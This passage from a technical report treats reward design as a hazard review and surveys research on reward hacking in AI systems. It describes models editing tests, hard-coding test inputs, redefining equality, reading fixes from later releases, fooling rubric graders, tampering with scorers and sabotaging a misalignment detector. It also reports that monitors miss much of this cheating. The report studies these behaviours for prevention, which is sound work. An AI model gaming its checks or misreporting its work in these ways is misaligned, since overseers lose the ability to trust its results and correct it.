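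The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a model had failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. This selection also favours tests that are too strict over tests that accept incomplete work, because models pass the lenient ones easily. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI also found that a model can pass by remembering the task. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew the name from the software's release notes. This is a case of OTHER THAN, because the model used memory to earn credit intended for problem-solving.

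OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

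This audit also looked for tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, so reviewers who rely on AI agents may miss many of these PART OF faults. They are more dangerous in training than overly strict tests because they reward bad work rather than withholding reward from good work.

The audits do not show how often training tasks have these faults. But developers can build training tasks from software projects in the same way, with tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change. It would be optimistic to expect far fewer faults in tasks that have not had a similar review.

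### How often models exploit tests

A fault in the tests matters more if models exploit it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the written request. They told the models to follow the request and to stop if the tests were wrong. A solution that followed the request could not pass, so they counted every pass as cheating.

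GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from SWE-bench in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On simpler tasks with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. Some counted how many times the test had called their function and changed the answer accordingly.

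These rates probably overstate cheating on ordinary tasks, where a model can also pass honestly. They also describe models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment is still useful because it shows which changes to the task reduced cheating:

- **Wording.** On one set of simple tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%.
- **A way out.** When models could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
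- **Access.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from writing special cases.

These changes differ in how they affect the reward. Making the tests read-only removes one way of earning it. Stricter wording leaves the reward unchanged, so a special case still earns 1 point if the model tries it, and further training could make such special cases more frequent. Giving the model a way out has the same weakness unless the grader also rewards a justified flag.

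Using a second AI model to detect cheating is only a partial safeguard. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the simple tasks but 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

### Rubrics

When no program can check an answer, developers may write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have an AI model decide which ones the answer meets. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is 1 when the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is its weight, the reward is

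$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric is easier to review than a reward model because people can read it, but its criteria may be wrong or the grader may misapply them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable AI models checked the grades. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

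| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21% | Between 19% and 28% |

Results on an outside medical benchmark supported the checkers' judgements. The score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The researchers had also tested the graders on the untrained model's answers. The weak grader wrongly gave credit on 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. These percentages have different denominators from those in the table, which counts only new credits. Still, a developer who saw the 10% figure before training might not expect most of the later gains to be false.

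The mistakes fit the guide words well. In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion (PART OF). In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that wasn't in the answer (NO). In 29%, it accepted a related but different point, or anything on the same topic (OTHER THAN). The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same. A team could therefore use these patterns to write test answers before training. For the medicine chatbot, one answer might name a drug but leave out the required dose, and another might name a similar drug.

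A better grader does not fix a bad rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a strong grader in which judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria about whether the answer mentions something. The trained model's answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

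Calculating two scores by hand can reveal this fault in advance. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine of the form "mentions X" and one that reads "contains no false statement". A long answer that mentions all nine points but includes a false statement scores 0.9. A short, accurate answer that mentions six of the points scores 0.7. The accurate answer scores higher only if the criterion on false statements weighs more than three times as much as each of the others.

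Some answers persuade the grader by claiming to satisfy the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that increasingly made such claims while leaving out the derivation or explanation the rubric asked for. At one point in training, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Developers could require these quotations from the start.

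Most remedies for faulty rubrics act during training. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before reinforcement learning begins, which is closer to the purpose of a HAZOP.

### Written principles as the intent column

Some developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These could fill the intent column for a language model. They describe outcomes in ordinary language and include things to avoid, and people outside the company can read and criticise them.

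Written principles are less useful for checking a reward if they also produce it. A developer might give its principles to an AI judge and train on the judge's choices. Comparing the document with those choices can show that the judge misapplies a principle, but not that a principle is missing. If the document never mentions children's doses, the comparison will not reveal the omission. The team then needs another source of intent, such as pharmacists, patients or a list of harms drawn up for an STPA.

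A document also has to settle conflicts between its aims. Revel and colleagues needed a rule for cases where one text was more helpful and the other less harmful. They write that helpfulness takes priority, but then explain that the less harmful text wins. A long document covering thousands of situations will probably contradict itself on such conflicts too, since even a short technical note did. The company's priorities may also differ from those of the people its model affects.

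The team can check principles more easily by turning them into pairs of answers. For "do not give false reassurance", one answer could tell a patient with chest pain not to worry and the other could advise urgent help. The team can then compare their scores under the reward model or the rubric, as with the robot's ranked trajectories. If reviewers can't agree on which answer better follows the principle, the document isn't precise enough to define the intended behaviour in that case.

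## What the methods assume about training

A team that uses its list of high-scoring behaviours to predict what the trained system will do makes several assumptions about training, usually without stating them. Most are reasonable for a small robot trained from scratch in a simulator, but several are doubtful for a large language model, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that some of them fail.

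### Training favours whatever scores well

Comparing returns is informative only if training moves towards the higher return. In a small environment that a program can model completely, value iteration is guaranteed to find a best policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that such guarantees mislead people about larger systems. The guarantees apply only if the system explores thoroughly, and a robot that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

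In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, grab it and find the bin, and none of these involves the button. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no learned tendency to press it. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and doubts that ordinary training produces one. The usual counterargument is that training selects for high scores. Turner replies that it selects equally for everything that accompanies a high score, and that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Turner's essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without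 learning a model of the environment.

Most of the failures on a reviewer's list are still possible if this argument is right. The delivery robot can learn shuttling without any concept of reward. If it reverses by accident and collects 0.1 points on the way forward again, it becomes slightly more likely to repeat the movement. Turner endorses imagining high-scoring policies to generate possible failures, provided that someone then asks whether training could plausibly produce each one. A team could add a column to its worksheet for the answers. An untrained policy will reverse by a metre within seconds, so it could plausibly learn shuttling. It can learn to hit someone on a blocked pavement only if the training streets include blocked pavements and it has an accident on one.

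Turner also advises researchers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximise. That advice goes too far for someone designing a reward. The boat in CoastRunners presumably had no representation of its score either, but a better reward would still have stopped it circling.

### Models that track the grader

The argument is weaker for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that this case still needed analysis. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that coding agents now reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale. Many of those rationales present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so they are poor evidence of the model's aims.

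*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers wrote artificial documents, such as papers and news articles, in which graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses the style that graders reward in its documents, minus how often the second copy uses that same style. A model that ignores the documents has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority's preference has a negative gap.

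The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. To check the method, the researchers also measured a model that another group had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model.

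This evidence comes from one run, and the measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that pursues approval for some other purpose. The result therefore doesn't refute Turner's claim about what systems primarily value, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a trained language model ignores its reward.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from Anthropic, a large model trained on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model took seriously harmful actions to raise its score, but it appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader.

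A list based on the real grader is incomplete for such models, because they can act on false beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a version that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Nobody reviewing the real reward would have listed that behaviour. Developers can test whether a model acts on such beliefs by planting false cues about the grader and measuring the grader gap at intervals during training.

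### Goals that fit the training levels

A system can also learn a goal that differs from both the reward and the intent. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual terms for this in 2019. The base objective is the signal that drives training, and a mesa-objective is an objective that the trained network itself pursues. The essay *Reward Function Design* explains how the two can differ in a system that plans ahead. Such a system judges a plan by a learned estimate of its value, and the real reward corrects the estimate only after the system has carried out the plan. People who refuse an addictive drug show the same difference, because they judge the drug by their learned values even though taking it would be rewarding.

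The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin after the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

Success rates can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels when tested, while a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to seek coins. The paper suggests that the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

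More varied training levels reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent could handle coins placed anywhere. Running to the wall no longer always collected the coin, so the same reward distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the wall. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* proposes a larger reward for reaching the coin quickly. That would probably not help on the original levels, where running right is also the fastest way to the coin.

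Designers can look for coincidences before training by listing what else is always true when the system earns a reward. If every customer in the simulator lives behind the last door on the left, going to that door earns the delivery robot the same 19 points as going to the customer. The designers can then put customers behind different doors. They will not think of every coincidence, but the obvious ones are easy to remove.

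### How hard training searches

A weak search may never reach a listed behaviour, while a strong one may find exploits that nobody listed. In an invented example, a developer generates *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, one answer in 1,000 exploits a fault in the scorer and outscores every honest answer, but is worth nothing. The best honest answer has a true quality of 1 when *n* is 10, and this rises by 1 each time *n* grows tenfold. The developer keeps an exploit with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% when *n* is 10 and 63% when *n* is 1,000.

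| Answers generated | Chance that the exploit wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

The winning score rises all the way down the table, but true quality peaks and then falls sharply. A pilot with ten answers would probably not reveal the problem. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured are the historical basis for expecting it.

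Newer results that Wang and colleagues survey suggest that changing the method doesn't remove the problem. Models trained directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, can start to get worse before finishing one pass through the data. Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows the decline, but each round helps less. For a broad class of methods that choose among finished answers, as in the table, a rise followed by a fall is inevitable. Graders that reason before scoring do better in validation tests, but their advantage often shrinks or reverses when a policy trains against them. Good test results for a grader therefore don't show how much optimisation it can withstand.

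The size of an incentive roughly indicates how much training it takes to affect behaviour. Bumping into the customer at the handover gains the delivery robot 0.01 points by saving a second. If returns vary by about 1 point between trips for other reasons, it would take about 80,000 trips of each kind to detect that difference reliably in the averages, so a short training run is unlikely to be affected by it. Shuttling for a whole episode gains 20 points over prompt delivery, a difference that would be detectable almost at once. Capability also matters. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks learned exploits that smaller ones did not.

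Some rewards would be safe however strong the search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The robot's reward fails this test even with the repaired progress bonus, because hitting someone halfway scores −5.5, which is higher than the −6 for standing still. The definition is demanding because one bad pair of policies is enough for a reward to fail, even if training would never produce either policy.

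Developers can use a strong AI system to search for ways to exploit a reward before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this for a language model that learns to repair software. In one recorded hack, the model installed a later release of the program it was supposed to fix and read the repair there. Before training, the developers had a "hack agent" look for exploits in the training environments. They closed the gaps it found and ran it again until it could find no exploit in any environment. A clean result shows only that this agent found no exploits, so a model that becomes more capable during training may still find some.

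Developers also need a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward. If the reward keeps rising while that measure levels off, they should stop training and look at the outputs.

### The same reward under a different description

Two systems can learn different things from the same reward. This is less of a concern for a small network that starts from random weights, although the algorithm and the training situations still matter. A language model starts with associations from its earlier training text, and its prompt describes the intended task, so both can also affect what it learns from the reward.

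Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

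The researchers then changed how the training prompt described cheating. Giving models permission to cheat, which is called inoculation prompting, made them much less misaligned in other respects, while strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission has no reason to connect cheating with deception and sabotage.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 coding problems. They changed the tests to require wrong answers. A model could still pass by making the program exit before the tests ran, or by recognising a test's input and returning the expected output. They trained several models under each condition and averaged ten measures of misalignment, such as whether a model would make up a rule violation by a colleague to gain influence.

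| Treatment | Learned to hack | Misalignment score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| No special framing | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Prompt permits hacking during training | Yes | Close to models that never hacked |
| Documents presenting hacking as acceptable, before training | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

The roughly 56,000 documents in the last row were an attempt to give the model a lasting belief. They seemed to work, because the model defended reward hacking when questioned and under pressure. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Asking a model what it believes about an exploit is therefore a poor way to predict what it will learn from using it.

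The protective effect of permission is less certain than the original result suggests. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Anthropic has also found that more passes through the training data sometimes weaken the effect.

A worksheet that lists only reward terms would be identical for all of these models. A team should therefore treat the training prompts as a node, and record whether the prompt forbids, permits or doesn't mention each known exploit. A strict ban on an exploit that still earns full reward deserves particular attention, because any cheating that continues teaches the model that breaking an explicit rule earns reward. Fixing the tests is the better remedy where possible. Permitting an exploit can make the model learn hacks faster, so permission suits exploits that developers cannot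 find or close.

### Systems that can reach the scorer

The calculations so far treat the reward function as fixed and out of reach. To represent a system that can interfere with it, write the reward at time *t* as

$$r_t = R(s_t;\, \theta_t)$$

where *s* is the state and θ stands for the scorer's stored settings. Everitt and colleagues, who analysed this problem formally, speak of reward tampering when the system's actions can change θ or corrupt the information that *R* receives.

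Suppose the delivery robot's software reads the progress rate of 0.1 from a file that the robot can edit. If the robot changes the rate to 1 before setting off, a prompt delivery earns 10 + 100 − 1 = 109 points instead of 19. That trip would be missing from a table that lists only trajectories in which the scorer never changes.

One proposed solution is for the system to judge each plan by the settings in force when it makes the plan. The robot would then value the edited trip at 19 points and gain nothing from editing the file. This suits a system that plans with an explicit reward function. But ordinary training uses whatever reward it receives, so if the robot once edits the file by accident, training will reinforce that action.

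Corrupting the information a reward function receives is often easier than changing the function itself. A robot penalised for collisions could leave the penalty intact and cover its contact sensor. *Reward Function Design* describes the problem more generally, noting that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught. A reviewer should therefore write each penalty as a penalty for detected harm and ask how the system could avoid detection.

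The boundary between tampering and finding an unintended solution isn't always clear. Turner argues in a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, that recent exploits are compatible with the 2022 essay. One reader objects, citing an AI system that was told to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer to return zeros. Reviewers don't need to settle that debate, since the timer needs protection either way.

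Qi and colleagues report that their model would tamper with its own reward function. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

The safest assumption is that a capable agent will eventually reach anything within its permissions. A team can list every file, sensor and person that the scorer depends on, and mark those that the agent could change or influence. The scorer should run on a separate machine where possible. This protects its settings, but the team still has to check the accuracy of its sensor readings independently.

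### Changes between training and use

An expected return is an average over the training conditions. If the system is used in different conditions, a reviewer may have calculated the wrong average, and the system may behave in ways that were not tested in training. For example, a robot trained on dry, empty streets may be used on wet, crowded ones. Senczyszyn and colleagues found their drone's weakness in wind by varying a trained agent's surroundings.

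A small change in a prompt's wording can change whether a language model exploits a loophole. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that trained with an extra sentence in the prompt, which said that the test would pass if the model did the task without errors. They exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time, and almost stopped when the researchers removed the sentence. The drop was welcome, but a test without the sentence would have missed the behaviour.

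In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden behaviour by training GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asking it general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When a prompt asked the model to format its answers as Python text, which resembled the training material, the figure rose to 25%.

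After inoculation prompting, a prompt similar in form to the training prompt could also bring out the misaligned behaviour, even if it had the opposite meaning. The models learned by imitating examples, so the rates may not apply to reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller but did not disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to how developers train current models. A safety test therefore needs versions with and without features of the training prompts.

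The specification can also change during training, for example if designers raise the collision penalty in stages, as Knox and colleagues suggest. While the delivery robot's penalty is below 6, immediately hitting someone scores higher than standing still. A team that checks only the final penalty would miss this. Behaviour learned in one stage carries over into the next, so the team should calculate the returns for the first, middle and last versions. When developers retrain a reward model or replace a grader during training, they need to score the same trajectories and test answers again.

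### Faults that need each other

Judging each row of a worksheet on its own works when the parts of a specification affect different behaviours, but two faults that are harmless individually can do damage together.

The delivery robot's worksheet includes a time limit much longer than the trip and a progress bonus with no deduction for moving away. The next table shows the best possible return on a clear street for each combination of time limit and bonus rule, using 110 seconds as an example of a tighter limit.

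| | 110-second limit | 600-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Deduction for moving away** | 19 points, delivery after 100 seconds | 19 points, delivery after 100 seconds |
| **No deduction** | 19.4 points, delivery after 110 seconds | 39 points, delivery after 600 seconds |

The long limit does no harm when there is a deduction, because the robot gains nothing by using the extra time. If the limit is tight, leaving out the deduction delays the parcel by at most ten seconds. A reviewer could therefore reasonably mark either fault as minor, but together they make the parcel more than eight minutes late.

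The Anthropic experiment may contain a similar pair: a strict warning against cheating and tests that can be exploited. Together they produced the worst results. The warning presumably does no harm when there is nothing to exploit, and exploitable tests did much less damage when the prompt permitted cheating.

Designers can test for these combinations by recalculating returns with the proposed repairs switched on and off. The robot's worksheet contains ten repairs, which give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in total. A program could score a file of saved trajectories under all of them in moments. For larger specifications, it is more realistic to test pairs, starting with faults that involve the same event or the same stretch of time. This test can find only combinations that affect the saved behaviours, so the team should also rerun any automatic search for high-scoring behaviour.

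The following table sets out the assumptions, with the goal and the specification's stability on separate rows because they need different checks.

| Assumption | Sign that it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours whatever scores well | A high-scoring behaviour never appears, or the system follows false cues about its grader | Record how training could first reach each behaviour, and measure the grader gap during training |
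| The reward singles out the intended goal | The system goes to the usual place when the target has moved | List what always accompanies the reward and vary it |
| The team knows how hard training will search | The score rises while a separate measure of quality levels off | Search for exploits with a strong agent, and stop training when the measures separate |
| The specification alone fixes what the system learns | Runs with the same reward behave differently outside the task | Review the training prompts, repair known exploits and test unrelated behaviour |
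| The system cannot alter the reward signal | The system can edit the scorer's files or influence its sensors | Separate the scorer and check its readings independently |
| Training and use share conditions | Behaviour changes when a prompt or scene resembles training | Test with and without features of the training material |
| The specification stays fixed | Someone changes a weight, a grader or a limit during training | Recalculate the returns for every version |
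| Reviewers can examine failures one at a time | Repairing one fault changes how another behaviour ranks | Recalculate the returns with repairs switched on and off together |

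## Judging how complete the list is

Before training, a team has to decide whether its list of failures is good enough. "Complete" could mean that every prompt has an answer, that the list covers every known type of failure, or that it contains every failure the specification has. A reviewer can check the first two directly. For the delivery robot, the reviewer would check that all 90 guide-word questions have answers and that each of the 14 known types has either an instance or a reason for "none".

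The team wants a list of every actual failure, but it cannot confirm that it has one by inspecting the worksheet. The robot's team could answer all 90 questions and still overlook the doorstep collision, which depends on the order of two signals that belong to different nodes.

Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, sets the more practical standard that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Each worksheet cell should therefore contain a failure, a reason why there is none, or the words "not examined", because a blank cell is easy to mistake for a finding of no failure. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) describes a "check the box" mentality in the process industries, where accident investigations show that reviews miss some hazards.

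### What expert teams miss

Chemical companies have used HAZOP for decades, so they have the most experience of what it overlooks. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, observes that accidents still happen despite the many studies companies have done since a 1992 US safety standard. This doesn't show what share of hazards the studies found, because an accident can also come from a hazard that a study listed but nobody dealt with. Measuring what a study missed requires a second list of hazards to compare it with.

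The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies, describes such a comparison. At several sites, two equally expert teams each studied the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy does not give the number of sites or scenarios, and it has an interest in showing that HAZOP works. It also attributes most misses to studies that left out start-up, shutdown or maintenance, or that lacked expertise or accurate documents. Because misses can be explained this way, the claim that a good HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios is hard to disprove.

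Its account of where the misses occur is more useful. It reports that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, and that over 80% of the audited HAZOPs neglect those periods. By analogy, a team reviewing a reward should spend extra time on the start of an episode, the time limit, sensor faults, blocked routes and changes to the reward during training.

Primatech, the consultancy where Baybutt worked, groups the causes of missed scenarios into limits of the method, people's behaviour in the sessions, and poor quality control. It lists HAZOP's poor handling of multiple and compound deviations among the limits of the method. The robot's long time limit and its one-sided progress bonus together make a compound fault of this kind.

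Repeating a study may make its list more complete. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examined oil and gas facilities in Indonesia and found that later rounds tended to identify safeguards more completely. However, a study can identify safeguards thoroughly and still miss hazards.

Changing the method may help more. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that HAZOP and fault-tree analysis rest on assumptions about what causes accidents, and that these assumptions are no longer complete. Leveson co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and so has a stake in how STPA compares with the older methods. Neither this argument nor the trial of FMEA and STPA by Rismani and colleagues shows what share of real failures each method finds.

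None of the studies of reward functions described so far measures a detection rate either, though an unpublished or little-known trial may exist. A researcher could run one by planting faults in a specification, giving it to teams that have not seen it, and training several systems on it. The researcher could then count how many planted faults each team found and check whether training produced any behaviour that nobody had listed. Ten planted faults would be too few, because finding seven of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The measured rate might also overstate how well the method works, since planted faults are ones that somebody was able to think of.

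### Estimating what two teams missed

A company can estimate how many problems it has missed by having two teams examine the same specification separately and counting the problems that both teams find. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population in a similar way, by marking a batch of fish, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 24 failures and team B finds 20, with 12 on both lists. Team B found half of the failures on team A's list. If it also found half of all the failures, its 20 findings imply a total of 40. In general, if the teams find *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> failures with *m* in common, the estimated total is

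$$N \approx \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{24 \times 20}{12} = 40$$

Together, the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different failures, so they probably missed about 8. The estimate depends heavily on how many failures both teams found.

| Failures on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 34 | 14 |
| 12 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 14 | 34 | 30 | 4 |

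Deciding whether two entries describe the same failure takes some judgement. One team might write "drives back and forth" and the other "delivers in the last second", although the progress bonus causes both. The teams should agree beforehand to match entries by cause. They should also calculate the returns first and remove entries that give the system no advantage. These false alarms rarely appear on both lists, so leaving them in makes the estimate too high.

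A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two teams miss things independently. Some failures are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 failures, of which 20 are easy and 20 are hard, and each team has a 90% chance of finding an easy one and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each team finds 20 failures, with 16.4 in common. With these averages, the formula estimates a total of about 24.4 failures. The teams have found 23.6 between them, so they seem to have missed less than one, but they have missed more than 16.

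Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. If nobody on either team knows that the training software clips rewards, both will miss every failure that clipping causes, and comparing their lists won't reveal the gap. The same caution applies to the consultancy's figures. If each team independently missed 5% of the major scenarios, both would miss only 1 in 400 of them. But both teams used the same method and probably worked from the same drawings, so the true rate is likely to be higher.

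The company can reduce this problem by making the teams different. One could apply guide words to the reward terms while the other starts from possible harms, and only one might include a specialist in the training software. The overlap may then be small because the teams looked in different places, which would make the estimate too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating before training, and two different teams will probably find more failures between them.

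### Complete relative to stated knowledge

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anyone builds it, have a definition of completeness that a team can prove. In obstacle analysis, which Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier set out in 2000, an obstacle is a condition that would prevent a goal from being met. A list of obstacles *O*₁ to *O*ₙ is complete for a goal *G* if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs, given what the analysts have written down about the world (Dom, for domain knowledge):

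$$\{\neg O_1, \dots, \neg O_n, \text{Dom}\} \vdash G$$

The delivery robot's goal might be that every trip that earns the delivery bonus leaves the parcel with the customer. The designers write down that if the robot is at the right address, its hatch opens and an adult takes the parcel out, then the customer has the parcel. The obstacles are then a wrong address, a stuck hatch and no adult taking the parcel out. If none of these occurs, the goal follows, so the list is complete.

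But after the robot reaches the right address and the hatch opens, an adult passer-by could take the parcel out, and the customer would get nothing. The proof is valid, but the designers' statement about the world is wrong.

This kind of completeness is still useful because it gives reviewers something specific to check. It is hard to answer "Have we thought of everything?", but a courier could quickly say whether the person who takes a parcel is always the customer.

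### Why some misranking almost always remains

A team might hope to keep repairing the reward until no failures are left. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly impossible if a failure means any pair of policies that the reward ranks the wrong way round. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

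where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected returns under the true reward and the proxy. Without such a pair of policies, the functions are unhackable.

The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies under consideration must contain an open set, which means roughly that it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The theorem says that if two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all the policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first possibility.)

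An example with three outcomes shows why the result is so strict. Suppose their true values are 0, 4 and 10, and the proxy scores them in the same order, at 0, 6 and 10. A gamble with an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on both measures, so it ranks above the middle outcome by true value but below it by proxy score. If the proxy scored the middle outcome at 4.1, the rankings would differ only for gambles with between a 40% and a 41% chance of the best outcome. To remove the disagreement, the proxy must score the middle outcome at exactly 4.

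The theorem also holds if a team considers only policies that score close to the best possible return under one of the rewards, or only policies that are almost deterministic. If a team considers only a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without ranking everything identically. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

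The theorem means that "no misranked policies remain" is an unrealistic target for a team with a list of failures. Slightly changing either policy in a misranked pair usually produces another misranked pair, so there are normally infinitely many. An estimate such as 40 failures makes sense only after the team has grouped them by cause.

Many of these misrankings are harmless. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts cases where the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it matters little if its reward undervalues one. They suggest that a looser definition could ignore pairs of behaviours whose true values differ by less than some chosen amount.

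*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more attainable standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes as less strict. This standard compares the trained system with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if a policy optimal under it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

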